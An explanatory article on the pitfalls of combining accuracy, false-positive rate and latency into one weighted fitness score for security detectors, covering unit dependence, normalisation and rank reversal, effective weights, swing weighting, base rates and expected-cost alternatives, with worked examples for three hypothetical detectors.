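# Combining accuracy, false-positive rate and latency into one weighted score: problems and alternatives

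## What is a weighted fitness score, and why do builders of security detectors use one?

A weighted fitness score combines several measurements of a candidate system into a single number, multiplying each by a weight, so that a program or a person can rank the candidates. The word "fitness" comes from evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by breeding new ones from earlier ones and keeping those with the highest score. Builders of security detectors often use such scores. A detector here is a program that inspects a stream of items and flags the ones that look like attacks. Intrusion detection systems do this for network connections, malware scanners for files, spam filters for email, and misuse classifiers for requests to a language model.

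A useful detector catches attacks, leaves harmless items alone and decides quickly. These aims conflict, because a model that examines each item more thoroughly usually takes longer, and one that flags items more readily raises more false alarms. When an aim is measured, it becomes an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A weighted fitness score is the most common way to combine several objectives into one.

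### What builders measure

Most detectors give each item a detector score, which is higher for more suspicious items, and flag every item that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms, as Google notes in a quiz question about spam filters, but it also lets more attacks through. One trained model therefore yields many detectors, one for each threshold.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, and a detector flags 990 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless items. It misses 10 attacks and correctly passes 970 harmless items. We can calculate four quantities from these counts.

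- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3.0%. Another name for it, which Google gives in its machine-learning course, is the probability of false alarm.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that the detector misses, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1.0%. Many papers report the complement, 99.0%, under the name of detection rate or recall.
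- Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly: 990 + 970 out of 2,000, or 98.0%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, here 50%.

The share of traffic that is an attack, called the base rate, is often very different in a test set than on a live network. Cheng, Shang and Qian point out in *Detection-Rate-Emphasized Multi-objective Evolutionary Feature Selection for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) that normal traffic usually far outnumbers attacks, so a system that labels everything as normal can still have very high accuracy. If one connection in a thousand is an attack, that system is right 99.9% of the time but detects no attacks.

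Latency is the time between an item's arrival and the verdict on it. Because it varies from item to item, builders summarise it with the median, the time within which half of the items get a verdict, and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 out of 100 do. The 99th percentile shows how long the slow cases take. A malware scanner with a median of 5 milliseconds can have a 99th percentile of several hundred milliseconds if a few files are very large.

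### The formula

With these quantities in hand, a typical score for a detector is

S = w1 · accuracy − w2 · FPR − w3 · latency

The score S adds accuracy because higher is better and subtracts false-positive rate and latency because lower is better, so a search that raises S pushes towards higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and less delay. The builder picks three positive weights, w1, w2 and w3, before the search begins. Only their ratios affect the ranking, so doubling all three doubles every candidate's score but leaves the order unchanged.

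The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their objectives, or how much of one offsets a one-unit loss in the other. If w1 is 1 and w2 is 2, a detector whose FPR is one percentage point lower can be two points less accurate and still get the same score. For latency, the exchange rate also depends on whether the builder uses milliseconds or seconds.

Optimisation researchers call any such conversion of several objectives into one number a scalarisation. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) lists the weighted sum among the best-known scalarisations and writes it as a cost to minimise. Security papers either minimise a cost or maximise a score. For example, *AI-Powered Hybrid Intrusion Detection Framework for Cloud Security Using Novel Metaheuristic Optimization* (Alhusseini, Rouhi and Feizi-Derakhshi, 2026) uses the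 cost w1 · (1 − accuracy) + w2 · FPR + w3 · FNR, where the builder wants every term to be small.

The formula also appears in general engineering advice. Google Cloud's guide *Scoring approaches* tells users of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs using a language model, to combine metrics as "w1*A - w2*L - w3*M". AlphaEvolve can only maximise, so users put a minus sign in front of anything they want to reduce, such as latency.

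### Why a search needs to compare any two candidates

The clearest case is feature selection for intrusion detection. A data set of network traffic describes each connection by several dozen features, some of them redundant or noisy. Dropping those reduces the computation the detector needs and sometimes makes it more accurate. But UNSW-NB15, a widely used data set, has 42 features and so more than four trillion possible subsets, far too many to train a classifier on each.

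In 2017 Khammassi and Krichen used a genetic algorithm for feature selection. A genetic algorithm is a kind of evolutionary algorithm that represents each candidate as a string of symbols. For feature selection, the string has one bit per feature, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". The algorithm starts with a collection of strings. For each string, it trains and tests a classifier and computes a fitness score. Strings with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm splices pairs of parents together (crossover), flips a few bits at random (mutation), scores the offspring and repeats. At the end it returns the best string it has found.

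Khammassi and Krichen's fitness score, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, was a weighted sum of the classifier's accuracy and the reciprocal of the number of features:

fitness = w1 · accuracy + w2 · (1 / number of features)

The reciprocal grows as the subset shrinks, so the builders wanted both terms to be high. The score does not include latency, but the number of features plays a similar role, since a detector with fewer features has less to compute. On UNSW-NB15 and on KDD'99, an older collection of network connections, the method did better than earlier feature selection methods that used no evolutionary search.

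Because the score uses the reciprocal of the number of features, 1/n, it rewards removing a feature much more when few remain. Going from 42 features to 41 raises 1/n by about 0.0006, while going from 5 to 4 raises it by 0.05, about 86 times as much. If the two weights were equal, the search would accept a loss of up to five percentage points of accuracy to remove the fifth feature, but only about 0.06 points to remove the 42nd. Cheng and colleagues note that balancing the two weights is not trivial and strongly affects the results. In 2020 Khammassi and Krichen themselves switched to NSGA-II, a search algorithm that keeps the objectives separate and returns a set of trade-offs.

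Plenty of builders have stayed with the single number. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-population Diversity-guided Genetic Algorithm for Feature Selection in Network Intrusion Detection*, use

fitness = (1 − α) · accuracy + α · (1 − selected features / all features)

with α set to 0.01. Here each dropped feature earns the same amount, however many are left. The whole second term can never add more than 0.01, so a gain of slightly more than one percentage point in accuracy outweighs any possible saving in features. (The paper describes the search as minimising this quantity, which must be a slip, since its crossover step keeps the candidate with the highest fitness.)

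In that algorithm, Li and colleagues divide the candidates into groups and arrange each group in a chain. Each candidate crosses with its neighbour in the chain to produce two offspring, and whichever of the three has the highest fitness takes the original candidate's place. The fittest candidates of one group then move to the next group and replace its least fit members. For these replacements, the program must determine which of two candidates is better. If one has higher accuracy and the other uses fewer features, the program needs a rule that combines the two measures into a single number.

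The same need arises in other kinds of automated choice. A hyperparameter search trains a model many times with different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree or the threshold, and returns the best one. A leaderboard ranks its entries. Evolutionary tools often include the comparison in their code. One example in the documentation of OpenEvolve, a Python package for evolving programs, replaces the current program when the new one's "combined_score" is at least as high. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the user's evaluation code returns several things, including the separate measurements and notes on errors, but AlphaEvolve directly maximises only one of them, "a single, combined scalar value".

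A weighted score also lets a builder run a search unattended, because the formula already contains the trade-offs. This is useful because a search evaluates far more candidates than any person could. Cheng and colleagues ran theirs with 100 candidates over 500 generations, or about 50,000 evaluations in a run, and each new candidate meant training a classifier. Google Cloud suggests starting with a single objective, even though AlphaEvolve can track several, because one number is considerably simpler to reason about and debug. That is sound advice for a first attempt, and it explains much of the popularity of weighted sums, but the chosen weights may still be wrong.

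### Three detectors

Suppose a builder has to choose between three detectors for the same job and has measured all three on a test set in which half the items are attacks. The figures are invented but consistent with one another, and detector A is the one from the earlier counts.

| Detector | FNR | FPR | Accuracy | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 40 ms |
| B | 6.0% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 5 ms |
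| C | 3.4% | 1.8% | 97.4% | 26 ms |

A misses very few attacks, but it is slow and flags 30 of every 1,000 harmless items. B is eight times as fast and flags only 2 of every 1,000 harmless items, but it misses six times as many attacks. C is between them in every column.

Some comparisons need no weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A hypothetical fourth detector, D, has an FNR of 4.0%, an FPR of 2.0%, an accuracy of 97.0% and a latency of 30 ms. C beats D in all four columns and so dominates it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that a builder can discard a dominated option without loss. A weighted sum is consistent with this rule if every weight is positive. Each of C's terms is then at least as good as D's and some are better, so C's total must be higher.

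The rule cannot rank A, B and C, because none of them dominates another. A is the most accurate, followed by C and then B, but B has the lowest FPR and latency, followed by C and then A. Karl and colleagues describe dominance as only a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others incomparable. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. Among A, B, C and D, the front consists of A, B and C.

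A single score ranks them all the same. Take the formula for S, with accuracy and FPR as fractions and latency in seconds, and set all three weights to 1:

- A: 0.980 − 0.030 − 0.040 = 0.910
- B: 0.969 − 0.002 − 0.005 = 0.962
- C: 0.974 − 0.018 − 0.026 = 0.930

B comes first and A last. If the builder lowers w2 and w3 to 0.1, so that false alarms and delay count for a tenth as much against accuracy, A scores 0.9730, C scores 0.9696 and B scores 0.9683, which reverses the order. The detectors and the test set are unchanged, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights the builder chose.

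Karl and colleagues observe that it is often unclear how to define a trade-off before the possible solutions are known, but a weighted sum requires one at that point. Any score that ranks A, B and C depends on a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more attack, and how long a harmless item may wait for its verdict. The table does not supply that judgement, so the builder needs some other basis for choosing the weights.

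## What does a weight mean when the metrics have different units?

The weights in a combined score only set exchange rates between the metrics. An exchange rate has units, such as milliseconds per percentage point, so its value changes when the units change. Decision analysts call such a rate a value trade-off, and *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 mistakes people often make in setting one. Most people instead read a weight as a degree of importance. Builders usually choose weights that add up to 1, so 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 each for false-positive rate and latency looks as if accuracy decides 80% of the result.

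In the three-detector example, the score S has weights of 0.8 for accuracy, 0.1 for FPR and 0.1 for latency, with accuracy and FPR as fractions and latency in seconds. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to S, and an extra 80 ms of latency subtracts the same amount (0.1 × 0.080), so one point of accuracy offsets 80 ms. If the builder records latency in milliseconds without changing the weights, each millisecond subtracts 0.1, and a point of accuracy offsets only 0.08 ms.

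| Detector | S, latency in seconds | S, latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7770 | −3.2190 |
| B | 0.7745 | 0.2750 |
| C | 0.7748 | −1.8226 |

Changing the latency unit from seconds to milliseconds moves the top rank from A to B. Dividing the latency weight by 1,000 at the same time would keep the original ranking.

If the FPR weight stays at an eighth of the accuracy weight, the two detectors tie when a point of accuracy is worth about 47 ms, and A wins when it is worth more. The choice then depends on whether the builder would add 47 ms to every verdict to classify one more item in a hundred correctly. That is much easier to judge than whether the weights should be 0.8 and 0.1.

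### Three ways to rescale the metrics

The usual response is normalisation, which rescales every metric to a common range before the builder applies the weights. Three methods are common.

**Min-max** uses the lowest and highest values among the candidates:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

For a metric where lower is better, the numerator becomes max − x. The best candidate on each metric gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe this scaling as the most common choice for composite indicators, which are indices that combine several statistics to rank countries or universities. It assumes that the gap between the worst and best candidates is the right unit of measurement for each metric. It fails when all candidates tie on a metric, because the denominator is then zero. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, handles this by dropping the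 tied metric and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1.

**Z-score** uses the mean and the standard deviation:

x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Standardizing gives every metric a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumes that one standard deviation is a comparable step on every metric. Paruolo and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a distribution is very skewed or has a long tail. Latency can have such a distribution if a few candidates are very slow.

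**Reference values** come from outside the set of candidates:

x′ = x / r

Here r might be a latency budget of 50 ms or the latency of the detector now in use. A variant fixes two points, one that deserves a 0 and one that deserves a 1, and interpolates between them. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls this a global scale, as opposed to a local scale, which runs from the worst available option to the best. His example is three televisions at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest gets 10 and the most expensive gets 0. On a global scale where $6,000 gets 0 and $4,000 gets 10, those two get 4.75 and 4.0. This method assumes the builder can defend the chosen points.

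All three remove the dependence on units, since going from seconds to milliseconds multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same 1,000. The exchange rate is still there, though. Write s for whatever a method divides by, whether a range, a standard deviation or a reference value. One unit of accuracy then buys

(w_accuracy / s_accuracy) ÷ (w_latency / s_latency)

units of latency. With min-max and z-scores, s depends on which candidates happen to be in the set, so the exchange rate does too.

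### How a bad detector can change the winner

Suppose the builder uses min-max normalization with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for FPR and latency. A is the best of the three detectors on accuracy and the worst on the other two metrics, so it scores 0.60. B is the worst on accuracy and the best on the other two, so it scores 0.40.

A fourth candidate, which replaces the earlier hypothetical detector D, has an accuracy of 90.0%, an FPR of 0.5% and a latency of 10 ms. B dominates the new D because it is more accurate, raises fewer false alarms and is twice as fast, so nobody would deploy D. But including D widens the range of accuracy from 1.1 points to 8.0 points.

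| Detector | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| D | – | 0.35 |

Adding D reverses the order of the original three, from A, C, B to B, C, A. B's accuracy of 96.9% used to be the lowest in the set and counted as 0, but now it is near the top of a wide range and counts as 0.86. One percentage point of accuracy was worth about 95 ms of latency before D was added and is worth about 13 ms now.

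D could have been better and still had the same effect. If its FPR and latency are within the existing ranges, any accuracy below 96.35% puts B ahead of A. Z-scores have the same problem. With the same weights, A leads B by 0.49 without D, but B leads A by 0.81 with it.

Decision analysts call this rank reversal, a change in the order of existing options after someone adds or removes another option. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 articles on the subject and traces its first demonstration to *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983). Thomas Saaty's method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), derives priorities for the options by comparing them in pairs. In its standard form, the priorities under each criterion add up to 1, so a new option shrinks the others' shares. According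 to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), adding a copy of an existing option can be enough to reverse the order of the others. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) lists methods with reported reversals, including the weighted sum, which this literature calls simple additive weighting.

Rank reversal breaks an older principle. *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) takes it from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 treatment of decisions under uncertainty. One of their axioms is that adding options dominated by existing ones should not change which existing option is best. Adding D breaks both this axiom and a stronger one, that no new option can turn a non-optimal option into the best.

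Saaty and Luis Vargas argued that reversals are not always errors, because a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. Luce and Raiffa themselves gave a case where it does. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant picks salmon over steak because he doubts the kitchen. When he learns that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs, which he detests, he switches to steak because he thinks only a good restaurant would offer them. Zalkind accepts such a reversal, since the new option carried information about the old ones, but rejects one that comes only from the method's arithmetic while the person's judgements stay the same.

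By that test, the reversal between A and B is unjustified, because D provides no information about how many attacks A and B miss or how long they take. In another of Zalkind's examples, a person sees a new option with poor safety and decides to give safety more weight. A builder who sees a detector as inaccurate as D might similarly decide to care more about accuracy, but under min-max, adding D makes each point of accuracy worth less.

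The problem is worse inside an automated search, where the set of candidates keeps changing. An evolutionary algorithm might apply min-max scaling to each generation, with accuracy ranging from 60% to 98% in an early generation and from 97% to 98% in a late one. With a weight of 0.6, a percentage point of accuracy adds 0.016 to the score in the early generation and 0.6 in the late one, or 38 times as much. Scores from different generations are then not comparable, but a program that keeps the best candidate ever seen compares them anyway.

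Fixed reference points prevent this. If accuracy is scaled from 90% to 100%, FPR from 5% to 0% and latency from 50 ms to 0 ms, the same weights give B 0.79, C 0.67 and A 0.60, whether or not D is present. But the choice of reference points still affects how the metrics trade off. On these scales, one percentage point of accuracy offsets 15 ms of latency. If the accuracy scale ran from 0% to 100%, which sounds more neutral, a point would offset only 1.5 ms.

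### Nominal and effective weights

A metric's influence on the ranking depends on both its nominal weight, which is the weight in the formula, and how much the candidates differ on that metric. In the table of scores with latency in seconds, the accuracy term varies by 0.0088 between the best and worst detectors, the FPR term by 0.0028 and the latency term by 0.0035. Accuracy supplies about 58% of the total spread, despite its nominal weight of 0.8. With latency in milliseconds, it supplies about 0.25%.

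Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the gap between weight and influence with a dean who ranks professors by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the average is then 7/9 (0.778) for publications and 1/9 (0.111) for each of the other two. (The paper prints 1/63, or 0.016, for those two, but its general formula gives 1/9.) By this measure, publications have seven times the influence of teaching, even though the dean weighted them equally.

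Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, called this the effective weight in the 1960s. Stanley and Wang defined a variable's effective weight as the covariance between its weighted value and the total score, divided by the variance of the total. For the dean's index, the effective weights are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9.

Correlation between the scores also affects how much each one influences the average. If the dean gives all three scores a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the average is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. Professors who do well at teaching tend to do well at administration too, so the index partly counts the same thing twice. Standardising corrects for unequal variances but not for this double counting.

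Real indices show the same effects. Paruolo and colleagues measured how much the variance of an index would fall, on average, if one of its components were constant. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four components were about equally influential because they are strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues write that in such cases "the weights are little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same nominal weight of 2/7, but the average fall in variance was 67% for one and 9% for the other. They then looked for weights that would give each component its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tried, some of those weights were negative, so no set of positive weights could produce the declared importance.

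The Sustainable Society Index is the closest to the detector case because some of its components are negatively correlated, so countries that do well on one tend to do badly on another. Detectors A, B and C have the same pattern, since the most accurate is the slowest. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusion that such components should be shown side by side on a scoreboard, without a total. That advice only partly applies here, because an index is meant to measure one underlying quality while a builder has to pick a detector, but it is a reason to look at the separate columns before trusting the sum.

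*Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (Moran, 2026) ranks alerts from an intrusion detection system to decide which ones analysts should read first. One of its baselines gives equal weights of 0.5 to the severity of the suspected attack and the detector's confidence. Severity usually lies between 5 and 10, with a variance of about 1.5, and confidence between 0.5 and 0.95, with a variance of about 0.03. If Moran had added the raw numbers, confidence would have contributed only about 2% of the score's variance (assuming the two are uncorrelated), so he applied min-max scaling to both.

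With a detector trained on all the available features, the weighted sum got the same ranking quality score as sorting by severity alone at all four list lengths that Moran tested, for instance 0.9534 out of 1 for the top ten alerts. Nearly all the alerts had uniformly high confidence, so the confidence term could hardly change their order. Moran then trained a much weaker detector on only a few features, and the weighted sum scored 0.8215 for the top 100 alerts, against 1.0000 for severity alone. The quality measure favours sorting by severity, because it uses severity to grade the true attacks. Confidence had a nominal weight of 0.5 in both experiments, but it had almost no effect on the ranking in the first and made it considerably worse in the second.

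A small effective weight can be appropriate. If every candidate has an FPR between 0.20% and 0.21%, then FPR should hardly affect the choice. Min-max scaling wrongly gives it influence by stretching a gap of 0.01 percentage points over the whole range from 0 to 1. Monat gives an example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. After local scaling, the cheapest car wins easily, although its only advantage is a price about 1% lower.

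### Swing weighting

The remedy from decision analysis is to set the weights and the scales together. According to Aires and Ferreira, James Dyer proposed this for the Analytic Hierarchy Process in 1990, asking that the weights and the scores refer to the same range of values. Swing weighting bases each weight on the change from the worst value on that metric's scale to the best. The standard account of such trade-offs is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

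For the three detectors, the procedure would go like this:

1. The builder imagines a detector with the worst value on every metric, so an accuracy of 96.9%, an FPR of 3.0% and a latency of 40 ms.
2. She picks the metric that she would most like to move to its best value and gives that swing 100 points. Say she picks accuracy, from 96.9% to 98.0%.
3. She rates the other swings against it. Say that lowering FPR from 3.0% to 0.2% is worth a third as much, or 33 points, and so is cutting latency from 40 ms to 5 ms.
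4. She divides each number by the total, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The weights that favoured A imply that classifying 11 more items in 1,000 correctly is worth three times as much as cutting false alarms from 30 to 2 per 1,000 harmless items. Many builders would reject that once they saw it written down.

If she does believe it, the weights have to change when D arrives. The accuracy scale now spans 8.0 points instead of 1.1, so a full swing is worth about 7.3 times as much. Multiplying 0.6 by 7.3 and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives roughly 0.916, 0.042 and 0.042. A then scores 0.916, C 0.882 and B 0.874, which restores the original order. Belton and Gear defended their own proposal on similar grounds in 1985, saying that it caused no reversals if the weights changed along with the options.

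Systems engineers also recommend swing weights. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, list not using them among the mistakes that can lead a team to select a poor design.

People find this adjustment difficult. Monat collected studies that compared people's weight changes with the changes they should have made when a range changed, using an index where 1 means a full adjustment and 0 means none. Von Nitzsch and Weber found values from 0.17 to 0.75 in 1993, with a mean of 0.34. In our example, the builder has to raise the accuracy weight from 0.60 to more than 0.88 to keep A ahead of B. If she raised it to 0.80, which might feel generous, she would still choose the wrong detector by her own standards.

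Monat concludes that people think in terms of stable importance and that analysts should let them, using global scales with ordinary importance weights. Fixed scales suit a search because the ranges stop moving. But an importance weight on a fixed scale still implies an exchange rate between metrics, which the builder may never look at. How the analyst asks people for weights also seems to matter a lot. In a 1995 study by Fischer that Monat cites, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated trade-offs between metrics.

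This suggests asking for the exchange rates directly. If a builder decides that one point of FPR is worth two points of accuracy, and that 20 ms of latency is worth one, she can score the detectors in points of accuracy without normalising. A gets 98.0 − 6.0 − 2.0 = 90.0, B gets 96.25 and C gets 92.5. Adding D, or recording latency in seconds and converting the rate accordingly, doesn't change these scores. However, someone has to defend the two rates to colleagues who may prefer others.

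### When adding is legitimate at all

Even with well-chosen exchange rates, a sum may be the wrong form for the score. With three or more metrics, an additive score requires preferential independence, meaning that the trade-off between any two metrics does not depend on the levels of the others. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* (multi-criteria decision analysis), explain that the additive form rules out interactions in value between criteria, and they warn that criteria that are not really independent can mislead an unwary analyst. A weighted sum of raw metrics also requires the exchange rates to stay the same across the whole of each scale.

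Security detectors can violate the condition. Suppose a system handles 100,000 harmless items a day and analysts can read 500 alerts. An FPR of 0.2% produces 200 false alarms, so the analysts can read every alert, and the builder might accept 30 ms of extra delay to detect one more attack in a hundred. An FPR of 3.0% produces 3,000 false alarms, and the analysts can read only about one alert in six. Detecting the extra attack is now worth about a sixth as much, because an analyst will probably never see the alert, so the builder should accept only about 5 ms of delay for it. The trade-off between detection and latency depends on the false-positive rate, and no fixed set of weights can represent that.

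Sometimes a different choice of metrics solves the problem. The builder could replace the detection rate and FPR with the number of attacks per day that an analyst reads about, which already reflects how the two interact. Accuracy and FPR are also awkward to combine because accuracy already counts every false positive.

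## Why is it a mistake to add accuracy and false-positive rate as if they were separate?

Accuracy falls when a detector misses an attack and when it raises a false alarm. A score that adds accuracy and subtracts the false-positive rate therefore counts every false alarm twice. How much this matters depends on the base rate.

### What accuracy already contains

Suppose a detector checks N items, of which a share p are attacks. It misses p · N · FNR attacks and wrongly flags (1 − p) · N · FPR harmless items. It can make no other errors, so dividing by N and subtracting from 1 gives

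accuracy = 1 − p · FNR − (1 − p) · FPR

For detector A on the test set with 50% attacks, this is 1 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 98.0%, as before. Putting the expression into a score of w1 · accuracy − w2 · FPR (leaving latency aside) gives

score = w1 − w1 · p · FNR − [w1 · (1 − p) + w2] · FPR

The bracket contains both charges for false positives. The score depends only on FNR and FPR, and one point of FPR offsets

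[w1 · (1 − p) + w2] / (w1 · p)

points of FNR. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the exchange rate is 1.25 at a base rate of 50% and about 1,124 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At the second rate, a detector that catches every attack loses to one that catches none if its FPR is just 0.09 points higher.

Each missed attack lowers the score by w1/N. Each false alarm lowers it by w1/N through accuracy and by a further w2/((1 − p) · N) through the FPR term. With the same weights, a false alarm lowers the score 1.25 times as much as a missed attack at a base rate of 50% and about 1.13 times as much at 1 in 1,000. The ratio is above 1 for any positive w2, so this kind of score cannot penalize a missed attack more than a false alarm. A builder who thinks a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms would need a w2 of about −0.997 · w1 at the lower base rate, which would reward false positives and cancel most of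 their penalty through accuracy.

In practice, builders usually measure accuracy on a test set and then deploy the detector where attacks are much rarer. If half the test set is attacks, one percentage point of FPR counts as much as 1.25 points of FNR in the score. In a million live items with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, those changes amount to 9,990 false alarms and 12.5 missed attacks, so one miss in effect counts as much as about 800 false alarms. If 20% of the test set were attacks, the same weights would make one miss count as much as about 216. Either ratio might be reasonable, but which one the score uses depends on the share of attacks in the test set.

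Some scores count both kinds of error twice. The cost that Alhusseini and colleagues minimise adds weighted terms for 1 − accuracy, FPR and FNR. On a single test set, accuracy follows from FPR and FNR, so the cost has three weights for two quantities, and many different sets of weights give exactly the same ranking. Comparisons without explicit weights can have the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (Rezk, Harb and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on accuracy, recall, precision, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), FPR and specificity, then applies a Friedman test, which works on ranks. Specificity is 1 − FPR, so those two columns always rank the methods identically. On a single test set, all six columns follow from FPR and FNR.

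High accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly missed attacks or false alarms. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) includes a decision tree for detecting floods of malicious traffic on industrial networks. On one data set, the tree was 94.26% accurate but missed 29.5% of the attacks. Because attacks made up only about 17% of that test set, the misses lowered accuracy by just 5.1 points, and false alarms lowered it by another 0.6.

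### The same detectors with rare attacks

If one item in 1,000 is an attack, a million items contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless items. The table shows how the three detectors would classify them. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks.

| Detector | Accuracy, 50% attacks | Accuracy, 0.1% attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.0% | 97.0% | 990 | 29,970 | 3.2% |
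| B | 96.9% | 99.8% | 940 | 1,998 | 32.0% |
| C | 97.4% | 98.2% | 966 | 17,982 | 5.1% |
| Flag nothing | 50.0% | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | – |

The accuracy ranking of A and B depends on the share of items that are attacks, even though the detectors stay the same. A is more accurate if more than about 36% of the items are attacks, and B is more accurate below that. If only 1 in 1,000 items is an attack, flagging nothing is more accurate than using any of the three detectors.

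Most people find A's precision surprisingly low for a detector that catches 99% of attacks and passes 97% of harmless items. Ignoring how rare the attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

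Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% while keeping false alarms at 1 in 100,000 only reduces the 66% to 58%, so false alarms matter much more than missed attacks here. Several systems with published results had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high to meet this requirement.

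Test sets still contain far more attacks than most networks do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents following an attacker's planted instructions. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector tested in the paper had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. When 2% of the sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A builder therefore needs to know both how much harmless traffic there is and what it looks like.

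*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions), gives the same calculation for a fine-tuned model. The model's precision is 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack, 0.431 with 99 and 0.070 with 999. It is about 75 times as likely to flag a given attack as a given harmless input, but when harmless inputs outnumber attacks a thousand to one, most of the inputs it flags are harmless.

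The opposite imbalance can mislead a search for the best threshold. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, tested detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices, where about 95% of the test items were attacks. Lowering one model's threshold from 0.50 to 0.11 raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 88.7%, but its FPR rose from 30.8% to 68.7%. On a balanced test set, the same change reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 61.6%. Even if FPR is subtracted separately, with weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for FPR, the score on the attack-heavy set rises from 0.626 to 0.641. A search using that score would therefore choose 0.11 over 0.50, the threshold Tolay kept, even though 0.11 flags more than two thirds of harmless traffic.

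### Expected cost

There is a weighted sum of error rates whose weights mean something. If a missed attack costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_alarm, the average cost per item is

expected cost = p · C_miss · FNR + (1 − p) · C_alarm · FPR

Each weight is the frequency of the relevant kind of item multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it. Dividing by C_alarm leaves the ranking unchanged and replaces the two costs with their ratio, which is the number of false alarms that cost as much as one missed attack. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) use this form in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*.

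Let R be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For a million items with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, A costs as much as 10R + 29,970 false alarms, and B costs as much as 60R + 1,998. A is cheaper if R is more than about 560. If an analyst spends $20 of time on each false alarm, A is the better choice when a missed attack does more than about $11,200 of damage. B is cheaper than having no detector if a miss costs more than about 2.1 false alarms. C is never the cheapest of the three, because a random mix of A and B would do better.

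A plot of the detection rate against the false-positive rate, called an ROC curve, shows the same thing. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that all detectors with the same expected cost lie on a straight line on this plot, with slope

[C_alarm · (1 − p)] / [C_miss · p]

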